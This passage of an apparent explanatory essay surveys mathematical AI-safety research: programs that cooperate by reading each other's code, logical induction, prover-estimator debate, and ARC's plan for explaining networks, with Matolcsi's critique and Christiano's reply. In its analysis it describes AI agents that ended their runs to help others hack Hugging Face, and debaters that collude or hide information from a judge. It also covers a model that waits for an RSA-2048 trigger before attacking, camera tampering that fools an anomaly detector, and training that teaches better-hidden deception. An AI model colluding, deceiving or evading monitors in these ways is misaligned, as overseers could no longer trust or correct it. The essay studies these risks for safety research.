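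*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's own fellowship programme, gives him some support. The paper examines what a neuron adds to the output, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied what makes it switch on. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel, which are unrelated topics but share the answer "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were still spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for something related to the fact.

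If results like these hold up, they would give compact proofs better material and might help ARC find its advice. They would not by themselves be enough to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic. Even for the networks that pick the largest number, whose mechanism can be described in two sentences, turning that description into a tight guarantee took much more work. Even if a frontier model's neurons are readable, there may be far too many of them for anyone to know which combinations will matter on an untested input.

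## Mathematics of agents that reason about each other, and of oversight

Someone who could read a single network perfectly might still be surprised by what several networks do together. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took part in hacking Hugging Face. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) notes that some of the agents ended their own runs to get information for the others. Critch has worked on how programs behave when they can reason about each other since his years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A related theory concerns how people could supervise an AI more capable than they are by setting a second AI against it.

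### A dilemma for programs

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, and the same goes for B. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

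Now suppose the players are programs, and each reads the other's source code before it moves. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz considered a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and anyone who rewrites one copy to defect gets 1 instead of 2. But if a programmer adds even a comment to one copy, the two programs defect against each other.

FairBot is less strict and cooperates if it can find a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can express facts about programs because any program can be coded as a number. Mihály Bárász and colleagues developed the idea at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and published it in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

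FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. This is hard to guess, because each program waits for a proof about the other and neither is instructed to go first, so both searches seem bound to fail. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument, as he had himself.

### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that if arithmetic can prove "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true", then arithmetic can prove $\varphi$ itself. If we write $\Box\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ has a proof in arithmetic" and $\vdash$ for "arithmetic proves", then

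$$\text{if}\quad \vdash \Box\varphi\to\varphi, \quad\text{then}\quad \vdash\varphi.$$

By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ ("if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true") only when it can prove $\varphi$ itself. For example, if $\varphi$ is the false statement $0=1$, then $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ amounts to "there is no proof that $0=1$". If arithmetic could prove that, it could also prove $0=1$. So if arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

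The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's methods give a sentence $\psi$ that is equivalent to "if $\psi$ is provable, then $\varphi$":

$$\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi\to\varphi).$$

The argument then has four steps, all of which arithmetic can carry out:

1. Suppose $\psi$ has a proof. By checking it, arithmetic can also prove that $\psi$ is provable. Together with what $\psi$ asserts, this gives a proof of $\varphi$. So $\Box\psi\to\Box\varphi$.
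2. We assumed that $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$, so $\Box\psi\to\varphi$.
3. But that is exactly what $\psi$ asserts, so we have proved $\psi$.
4. Since $\psi$ now has a proof, $\Box\psi$ holds, and step 2 gives $\varphi$.

For the two FairBots, let $\varphi$ be "both programs cooperate". If $\varphi$ has a proof, each program finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates, which makes $\varphi$ true. This can be proved in arithmetic from the programs' code, so $\vdash\Box\varphi\to\varphi$. By Löb's theorem, $\varphi$ has a proof. Both searches therefore succeed, and each program gets 2.

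If arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because there is no proof that a defecting opponent will cooperate. The opponent can also be written in any language, since the proof concerns what the opponent does.

Critch points out that this conflicts with a natural way of thinking about choices. If the two programs run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, neither answer can affect the other, so it seems that either program could print "defect" and collect 3. But no program can get 3 from FairBot, because FairBot doesn't cooperate with programs that would defect against it. So when a program's code is open to inspection, we can't work out its best move by holding the opponent's move fixed.

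### Programs with limited time

The original FairBot could search for proofs forever. Critch studied a version that checks only proofs of up to $k$ characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this version cooperate only if such a proof fits within the limit.

The proof has to mention $k$, but writing $k$ takes only about as many characters as it has digits. So the proof's length grows roughly with the logarithm of $k$, while the limit is $k$ itself. Suppose, for illustration, that the proof needs $10{,}000+100\log_2 k$ characters. With a limit of 5,000, it would need about 11,200, so both programs would defect. With a limit of 20,000, it would need about 11,400, so both would cooperate.

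Critch turned this into a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Let $p(k)$ be a statement about the number $k$, and let $\Box_k$ mean "has a proof of at most $k$ characters". In a simplified form, the theorem says that

$$\text{if}\quad \vdash \forall k\,\big(\Box_k\,p(k)\to p(k)\big),\quad\text{then}\quad \vdash \forall k>\hat k,\ p(k)$$

for some threshold $\hat k$. He also proved that two programs with quite different code will cooperate, as long as each does so whenever it finds the right proof and allows itself longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. The paper thanks Tsimerman, among others, for helping to check the ideas, so MAISI's founders were already discussing this mathematics a decade ago.

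Critch's theorem relied on several assumptions about how efficiently a proof system can handle its own proofs. Duclaux and colleagues chose a specific proof system and proved everything they needed about it in Lean. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code, which is about 159,000 lines long, over about two months. This work removes any serious doubt that two such programs cooperate when $k$ is large enough.

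### Where cooperation breaks down

Nobody knows how large $k$ has to be. The theorem establishes that $\hat k$ exists but doesn't give its value, and Levine's (2026) survey *Math for AI safety* lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so searching all proofs of even a few hundred characters is infeasible. Duclaux and colleagues therefore proved what their programs do instead of running the searches.

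Small changes to a program can also reverse the result. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, which sounds friendlier than FairBot. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell asked in 2022 what happens when CupodBot meets the bounded FairBot with the same limit, and Duclaux and colleagues answered with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in FairBot's code gives CupodBot, and the same swap turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect, which gives it a payoff of 3 and CupodBot 0.

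Löb's theorem can also make programs defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect", and said it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that with a large enough limit it defects against everyone. If the program defects, "I cooperate" is false, so "if I cooperate, you will defect" is true whatever its opponent does. A proof of that statement would make the program defect, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. Three specialists missed this, which is a good reason to use Lean in this subject.

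Other cases are still open because they depend on a search that fails. One example is a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot. This program cooperates with FairBot because it finds no such proof. But FairBot cooperates in return only if it can prove this within its own limit, and proving that no proof of up to $k$ characters exists may take more than $k$ characters. Whether it takes more is related to an unsolved problem in logic.

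Real agents would rarely have each other's complete code, so Duclaux and colleagues also gave programs only partial information. In their simulations, eight programs played each other, and each saw probabilities for which opponent it faced. Each cooperated if it was likely enough to be facing a program it would cooperate with. When programs required an 80% chance, and these probabilities removed 47% of their uncertainty about the opponent, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, every simulated population ended up fully cooperative. When programs required certainty, only complete information was enough for cooperation. The exact thresholds depend on the choice of the eight programs. More generally, under partial information, even a cautious program can be exploited when its opponent isn't the one it expected.

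### How far this is from today's models

Unlike FairBot, a language model has billions of weights and usually picks its words partly at random. Guaranteeing the accuracy of a tiny transformer that finds the largest of four numbers was already difficult, so proving that a frontier model will cooperate is far beyond current methods.

Models could instead write short programs to act for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models submitted programs that read each other's code, and populations of models settled into approximations of the equilibria the theory describes. This brings the theory much closer to practice, but only for decisions that a model hands over to its program.

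Levine describes another approach, in which a program runs its opponent's code instead of proving things about it. For example, a program might cooperate outright 5% of the time, and otherwise simulate how its opponent would play against it and copy that move. Two such programs simulate each other simulating each other, but the chain stops after about 20 levels on average, and they always cooperate. With the payoffs above, a program that always defected against one of them would average $0.05\times3+0.95\times1=1.1$, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. This method doesn't require proving anything about a network. But each side needs a copy of the other, and a model that can detect it is in a simulation might behave differently there.

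People don't always want AI systems to cooperate. If one AI is supposed to report another's misbehaviour, the pair may get the best payoff by keeping quiet, and "mutual cooperation" is then collusion against the people in charge. Duclaux and colleagues interpret their results this way and suggest that designers control how much AI systems can learn about each other. So the mathematics that might help companies' agents keep agreements could also help them evade supervision.

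### Probabilities for unproved statements

FairBot treats a statement as either proved or not, but a program that runs out of time before finding a proof might still have good reason to expect cooperation. Similarly, mathematicians often consider a conjecture very likely long before anyone proves it.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this. If the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including $1+1=2$. Under the laws of probability, whatever follows from a statement is at least as probable as the statement. So a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of $1+1=2$, without doing any calculation.

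*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and two others, proposes a standard for the probabilities a reasoner gives to statements before it has finished calculating whether they are true. It treats these probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 30 cents. A slow process keeps proving theorems while the market runs. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to compute its trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days the market has run.

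Suppose the market keeps pricing "the $n$th digit of $\pi$ is a 7" at 15 cents, for larger and larger $n$. A trader can sell these shares, limiting the risk by waiting for earlier bets to settle before making new ones. About one digit in ten is a 7, so the trader collects 15 cents a share and pays out 10 cents on average. After 1,000 shares the profit is about \$50, and it keeps growing. A logical inductor can't be exploited like this forever, so its price must approach 10 cents, assuming there is no quick way to predict the digits.

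The same condition makes the probabilities consistent with each other. If a share in a statement costs 40 cents and a share in its negation costs 50, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of holding \$1 worth of shares. This trade works even if nobody will ever prove or refute the statement. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the theory values a trader's shares under every combination of truth values allowed by the theorems proved so far, and exactly one of the two shares pays in each combination.

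Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the condition. Each day it considers more possible traders and sets prices at which their combined trades can earn almost nothing. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses computing power very inefficiently and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run. A logical inductor could price those shares in $\pi$ at 90 cents for the first million days and still meet the condition. No finite test could therefore show that a language model fails the condition, so the condition is not much use for checking current models.

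Logical induction may be more useful as a model for theorists. Levine suggests that before a program has a proof, it could use a logical inductor's prices to estimate how likely an unfamiliar opponent is to cooperate. Critch used the theory to interest mathematicians in AI safety long before MAISI. In *Abstract open problems in AI alignment* (2016), he asked people "with a taste for theory-building" for a workable theory of reasoners with limited computing power. Such a theory would have to specify what a reasoner should do after a given amount of thought, which logical induction does not.

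### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate in 2018, when all three were at OpenAI. Two AIs argue about the answer to a question, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The three researchers hoped that a lie would be easier to expose than to defend, so that the person could judge answers they couldn't have worked out themselves.

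*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large, complicated change to a program. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it, and the second objects to a single step, where the code calls a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to check the version number.

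The 2018 proposal included a theorem that a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE with the help of two debaters who play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. With only one debater, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, where answers come with a short proof that the judge can check, like a completed sudoku. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

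A board game shows why an opponent helps so much. Suppose a game lasts at most 40 moves, with ten choices at each, so it can be played in up to $10^{40}$ ways. One AI claims that the first player can force a win. To test the claim, the judge has the two AIs play the game once, with the claimant moving first. If both play perfectly, the claimant wins exactly when its claim is true, and the judge has to follow only 40 moves. Every problem in PSPACE can be turned into a game of this kind.

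Debate with a fixed number of exchanges can solve the problems in one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with NP and lies within PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) starts from such problems.

The theorem's weakness is that it assumes the debaters play perfectly, which in the game above could require searching an astronomical number of positions. Real AIs have limited computing power, so a dishonest debater could win by leading the argument to a point where its opponent can't find the right reply.

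### Arguments too tangled to check

Beth Barnes described this difficulty, known as the obfuscated arguments problem, in 2020 after it arose in experiments with debate. Her example uses a number $x$ that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that $x$ is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors.

Suppose a dishonest AI claims that $x$ is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of $x$. Its honest opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which one. If the opponent picks a range, the dishonest AI divides it into ten smaller ones. A debate that lasts 20 rounds has $10^{20}$ paths. If only one of them leads to a factor, the honest AI has almost no chance of picking it, so the dishonest AI almost always wins even though both AIs know that its argument is wrong somewhere.

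Irving and two colleagues at first avoided the problem by requiring the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. In the software example, the debaters would have to explain every piece of the code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This loses much of the advantage of debate, which is that the debaters never have to write out most of the argument.

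### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the two AIs different jobs. The prover, Alice, answers the question and breaks her argument into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, not find a mistake in her argument. Alice then picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check. Alice gains the size of Bob's error if she was right about its direction and loses that amount if she was wrong.

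This deals with the tangled argument about primes. Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that he has no idea which. Each claim is then 90% likely to be true, although Bob is certain that the argument as a whole fails. If Alice picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, she is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 each time. The tenth time she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

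$$0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0.$$

Alice can do better only if she knows where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob has a strategy that keeps her gains of this kind close to zero and doesn't need much more computing power than she has.

But a dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a correct argument. Suppose that $x$ really is prime and all ten of Alice's claims are true. Bob again says that exactly one is false. He is completely wrong about $x$, but Alice can catch him in an error of only ten percentage points on any single claim. The protocol therefore works for honest provers only when their arguments are stable, so that small errors about the parts can't change the conclusion. If each part is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, an argument has stability $\rho$ when

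$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}]\le\rho\,\epsilon.$$

A low $\rho$ is good because training then needs fewer debates before it gets a useful signal. An argument with nine steps that must all be true has $\rho=9$, because Bob can spread a single error over all nine. If six of nine studies found that a drug works, and Alice concludes that most studies support it, Bob must cast doubt on two of the six to overturn her conclusion. He then has to be off by an average of a third on each of the six, so $\rho=3$. The number of debates needed is roughly $\rho$ to the power of the number of rounds. For five rounds, that is 243 debates when $\rho=3$ and 59,049 when $\rho=9$.

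If an honest Alice can find only unstable arguments, she loses even when she is right. This makes the method less useful but not less safe, because Bob can still defeat false arguments. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, since one wrong step invalidates the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that AIs could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean and use debate for the rest.

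An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and became co-authors, and the corrected version dates from July 2026. MAISI's plan to publish quickly risks errors like this, though in this case outside researchers checked the work.

The later paper *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) looks for a protocol suited to the particular question. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) returns to the setting in which a single AI must convince a judge, and extends the range of computations for which both the AI and the judge can work efficiently. With only one AI, there is no second debater to collude with.

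### What would have to be true of real debaters

Debate is much closer to present practice than FairBot or logical induction, because language models can already argue and judge. Experiments with them show some signs that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard question sets. But the theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assumes that people judge the final small claims correctly and that Alice can answer every claim in her own argument.

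Training also has to find a good Bob. The proof constructs him with a procedure that nobody could run, because every step uses the true answers. It therefore shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but not that training will produce one. The size limit is also large, with a factor of $2^{3q}$ when Alice makes $q$ claims at a time, or about 134 million for nine claims. Real training might need a far smaller Bob, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that research on supervising stronger systems should put learning at its centre, and the lack of a guarantee that training will find a good Bob is a good reason to agree.

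Even if training worked perfectly, the guarantee would only be about averages. Alice might be guaranteed to answer 99.5% of questions correctly, but the remaining 0.5% could include the questions where a lie does the most damage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also mention that people may make the same mistakes repeatedly, and that debaters could hide information in how they divide up an argument.

Collusion is less of a danger within the rules of the debate, because any reward one AI gains, the other loses. But if both AIs shared a goal other than the reward, such as getting harmful code approved, Bob might accept a low score to let it through. Developers may well use two copies of the same model as debaters, and those would know far more about each other than two unrelated models would.

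## Whether theory can be ready in time

Nobody can yet use any of this mathematics to show that a frontier model is safe, and some people doubt that anyone will before superintelligence arrives. One participant in *Mathematicians are feeling the doom* thinks that even three times as much alignment research as the past two decades produced would not come close to solving the problem. That claim is so broad that it is hard to check, but David Matolcsi has made a much more detailed case against the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan to calculate a network's behaviour from its weights.

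### A former insider's case against ARC

Matolcsi was a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had stopped believing in ARC's plan. He wrote three posts about the obstacles it faces, beginning with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). He gives the full plan roughly a 0% chance of success, and reports that his former colleagues usually say 10–20%. ARC recommends the posts to its readers.

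Matolcsi admits that his estimate of zero may sound overconfident. He says that so much is at stake that he would be obliged to go back and work there if his estimate were any higher. That's an odd way to arrive at a probability, so his arguments deserve more attention than his estimate.

ARC's plan depends on the "no-coincidence principle", which says that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the fact itself. The explanation need not be a proof. Take the conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13. Near a large number $x$, about one number in $\ln x$ is prime. If the primality of one number gave no information about the number two places further on, the count of pairs up to $N$ would be about

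$$\int_2^N \frac{dx}{(\ln x)^2},$$

which grows without limit. For $N$ = 1,000,000 this gives 6,247 pairs, but there are really 8,169. The estimate is low because the two numbers aren't independent. If one is odd, for example, so is the other. Correcting for divisibility by 2, 3, 5 and the other primes multiplies the estimate by 1.32 and gives 8,248, which is within 1% of the truth. Mathematicians find this sort of argument convincing, and ARC would like a formal language for it that a computer could apply to neural networks.

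Matolcsi thinks that creating such a language would be a revolution in mathematics, and he isn't sure that the principle is true. His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The smallest interesting one has rows $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The conjecture is that such a grid with $n$ rows exists whenever $n$ is a multiple of 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but nobody at ARC could find a simple reason why it should be. It is strange for a safety plan to have to depend on such a principle, though one unexplained conjecture would not defeat the plan, since ARC only needs explanations for what training produces.

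### Facts that have no explanation

Matolcsi's biggest fear is about what he calls empirical regularities. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama". Analyzing its weights won't explain why, because the reason lies in American politics, so ARC has to leave some facts unexplained. But if it also leaves "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" unexplained, it has given up on its original goal, which was to explain that behavior.

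The opposite mistake is just as bad. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A program that looked for the best explanation of what the model has learned might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never check whether the model is deceptive.

In a reply under the post, someone who appears to be ARC's Mark Xu argued that ordinary training already solves a problem like this. Nobody specifies which facts a network should memorise and which it should derive from others, but training it to lower the loss produces a sensible division between the two. A search for explanations might arrive at the same division if it had the right measure of a good explanation. Matolcsi answered that training allocates a network's capacity to whatever improves its performance. If a model behaves well only because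 it is waiting for a chance to seize power, that motive doesn't change its performance, so a search guided by performance could easily miss it. Matolcsi's argument is stronger, because Xu's analogy gives a reason for hope but no way of finding the motive.

Jacob Hilton, who now runs ARC's research, conceded more. He basically agreed that the task was daunting, and suggested the more limited aim of developing a framework for heuristic arguments well enough to work on neural networks. After further thought, he accepted that no realistic application could avoid empirical regularities, but he still expected them to become easier to handle once ARC had some explanations to work with.

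Paul Christiano, who devised much of the plan, returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director. In a new comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he wrote that ARC had dropped the idea Matolcsi objected to. It now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system, such as a program that plays chess against another program. ARC's researchers had once imagined accepting without explanation that a queen is worth nine pawns. Now they want to calculate how much losing a queen lowers the program's chance of winning, more accurately than they could by playing out games.

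Under the new plan, ARC doesn't have to decide which facts deserve an explanation. A network with a trillion weights would get a single explanation of about a trillion numbers, built up during training, and the estimator would use more computing time when someone wanted finer detail. ARC would allow brute facts only about data from the outside world, and would prefer the simplest ones that fit. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favours simple facts would reject it.

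This answers the conceptual objection well, but Christiano acknowledges that it makes the plan look more ambitious and moves the difficulty to an earlier step. ARC still can't explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. Matolcsi had written that he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" by one method that could explain several small networks doing different tasks, and ARC has not yet produced one. Matolcsi thanked Christiano for the update and said he was no longer close enough to the work to argue.

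### False alarms and secret signals

Even if ARC had good explanations, it would still have to use them to catch a dangerous model. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi discusses an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. During training, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. If the AI later steals the diamond and feeds the cameras a false picture, they will show the diamond for a different reason, and a detector that compares the reasons should raise an alarm.

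But suppose a robber attacks with a swarm of tiny robots and the AI defeats them with a swarm of its own. The reason is again new, even though the AI has done its job. Matolcsi expects such false alarms all the time, perhaps whenever a robber brings an unfamiliar drill, while his colleagues expected them only in more outlandish cases. Nobody could settle the disagreement because nobody had an algorithm to test.

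The Alignment Research Center's proposed remedy is to leave out half of the AI's actions and predict what the cameras would then show. If the AI was guarding the diamond honestly, the cameras would all show the diamond or all show an empty vault. If it was tampering with the cameras, half would show a diamond and half would not. But the test also flags an honest AI when the robber is the one tampering. If that AI had protected only half the cameras, the robber would have tampered with the rest, and the pictures would disagree. Michael Winer of the center wrote in June 2026 that anomaly detection was mostly on hold.

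The other use of the explanations is to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic. In his third post, *Low probability estimation*, Matolcsi imagines a model that becomes dangerous only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once. Suppose each trait appears in two of 10,000 test prompts. If the traits are independent, all three coincide with probability $(2/10{,}000)^3$, or eight in a trillion. If they always occur together, the probability is two in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The true probability depends on the people who write prompts, and the model's weights may contain no information about it. ARC holds that its estimates only need to reflect whatever the model has learned about such things, but after more than a year there, Matolcsi still couldn't explain what that meant.

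A deceptive model could also wait for a signal that no test will contain. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. A model might behave perfectly until it reads the factors, which it can check by multiplying them, and then attack. A random number of the right length has less than one chance in $10^{300}$ of being one of the factors. An accurate risk estimate would therefore be negligible, and training the model to reduce it would change nothing. ARC knew about this problem and, as far as Matolcsi was aware, had no solution.

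His critique is out of date in one respect. In 2025, ARC's only practical method for rare outputs did worse than a standard alternative, but the method that Wu and colleagues published in 2026 beat every alternative they tried, at least in networks with random weights. Christiano is nevertheless cautious in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He thinks that explanations very likely exist, but that finding them is probably much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

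The critic and the director both expect the full plan to fail, but they disagree about whether a 10% chance of success is realistic. Christiano thinks such a chance is well worth taking. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years, including its smaller benefits, could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. That reduction is four times the one in Gowers's calculation about mathematicians, though Christiano is estimating the value of the organisation he runs.

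### One semester and the forecasts

MAISI's first research semester starts in January 2027. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, reported that its timelines had shortened only slightly. In November its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* shortened them sharply. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

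If they are right, a number theorist who arrives in the Bay Area in January and spends three months learning the subject may have less than a year left to contribute. Pure mathematics usually moves far more slowly. For example, Oort stated his general conjecture in 1995, and the proof appeared in 2021.

The forecast changed a lot in one autumn and could change again. The group's main new evidence was an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at a single lab, and that speedup may not carry over to every other kind of expert work. The range also implies a 35–65% chance that AI will not beat top experts at nearly everything before 2028. A one-year project therefore has roughly even odds of finishing before AI reaches that level, while a ten-year project's chance of doing so depends almost entirely on the forecast being wrong or governments slowing AI down.

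Christiano thinks it would be a mistake for theorists to wait for more capable AI to do the work. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Even if people then delayed the most dangerous systems, he expects they would gain only months or years, and that immediate threats would take up most of their attention. AI systems might still produce conceptual research that looks good without being good, and people would need time to decide which of it to trust. An approach worked out beforehand would be very valuable.

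He also thinks that if ARC's bet is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. That makes the bet easier to defend on a short timeline, because ARC's researchers could then move to something else.

### If machines prove the theorems

MAISI's founders say that AI is overtaking mathematicians at what they currently do, and the proofs of autumn 2026 support this. The change has already affected safety theory. Resolution's formalisation of Hironaka's theorem, a foundation of singular learning theory, took about a week. According to Clark, a researcher worked with AI agents on two plans, one for people to read and a 112-page one that broke the proof into small steps. An agent then took over the detailed plan and started other agents to work out the mathematics, write the Lean code and keep the work on track. They wrote about 600,000 lines, and Resolution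 puts the cost at $135,000.

MAISI's first $10 million would pay for 74 projects of that size. A person who wrote 100 lines of Lean a day would need about 25 years to finish one of them. So there is no longer a good case for bringing in thirty professors to fill in the details of a known proof.

But the theorem already had a proof, and someone at Resolution had to see that a computer-checked version would open up the rest of the theory. Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that theorems and proofs were only ever a by-product of mathematics, and that its real product is human understanding. This fits AI safety rather well, even if it may sound like a convenient defence of the profession. A company that has to decide whether to release a model needs people who understand what a theorem assumes.

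In *Theory uplift differentially benefits safety*, Yudhister Kumar (2026) argues that making proofs easier to produce helps safety more than capabilities. Developers can make a model more capable by trying many things and keeping whatever works, but safety researchers may get only one attempt with a dangerous system, so they have more use for a theory that lets them predict what will happen. In May, Kumar predicted nearly superhuman mathematical AI by early 2027, and noted that the AI Futures Project's median date for a superhuman AI researcher was then December 2028. Between those dates, people would be able to check and understand models faster than the models improved.

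AI reached that mathematical level sooner than he predicted, but the period now looks likely to end much sooner too. On his original dates, it would have lasted nearly two years. If it began with the October 2026 proofs and the November forecasts are right, it will last at most about a year.

Kumar also complained that almost nobody was building the tools to turn $100 million of computing into mathematics useful for safety, though Resolution's $160 million grant has since made that less true. He thought institutions and skilled people were scarcer than money. This is an argument for something like MAISI, provided its visitors learn to direct AI agents as Resolution's researcher did.

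Several people who replied to Kumar thought he had misidentified the bottleneck. They said the hard step is turning a vague worry into a precise question, which comes before any proof. One of them believes there are basically no well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much with advanced AI. That seems too strong, because a proof of ARC's matching sampling principle with a usable algorithm would help, but such problems are certainly few.

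Kumar accepts that some questions are too far from mathematics for easily produced proofs to help much yet. His example is whether different AI systems would reliably converge on the same moral views. He thinks the problem of breaking a network into understandable parts is much closer to mathematics. There, he says, researchers can write down a definition, have a machine work out what follows from it, and change the definition if the result is silly. Something similar has already happened in research on programs that read each other's code, where using Lean exposed a mistake that three specialists had missed.

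### What AI does less well

If machines could also choose the right questions, even this case for recruiting people would weaken. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested a similar ability by asking AI models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans.

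Random guessing on 92 pairs would score 60% or more about one time in 25, so even the best model's result is only weak evidence of skill. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These models came out in the same months that AI was proving famous conjectures, so AI can apparently become good at proofs without gaining this kind of judgement.

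The experts' labels are opinions, though, and nobody knows which proposals would have made AI safer, so a model that disagreed with the experts might occasionally have been right. The results also don't show that a geometer new to the subject would get close to 77%. MAISI's visitors will bring good judgement about mathematics, but whether it carries over to AI safety is as uncertain for them as for the models.

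AI does much better when somebody gives it a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

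This is the best evidence for an empirical route that needs little new theory. It produced improvements within months on trained networks, while ARC's theorem is about random ones. If the remaining dangers are also measurable, the sensible plan is to list them and have thousands of agents work on them.

The title's "well-characterized" is an important limit, however, because a model that hides its aims during tests may get an excellent score. Christiano worries that punishing bad behaviour in training will produce models that simply try harder to avoid punishment, which for a capable enough model could include keeping people from finding out. A lower rate of measured deception could then mean that the model had become either more honest or better at deceiving.

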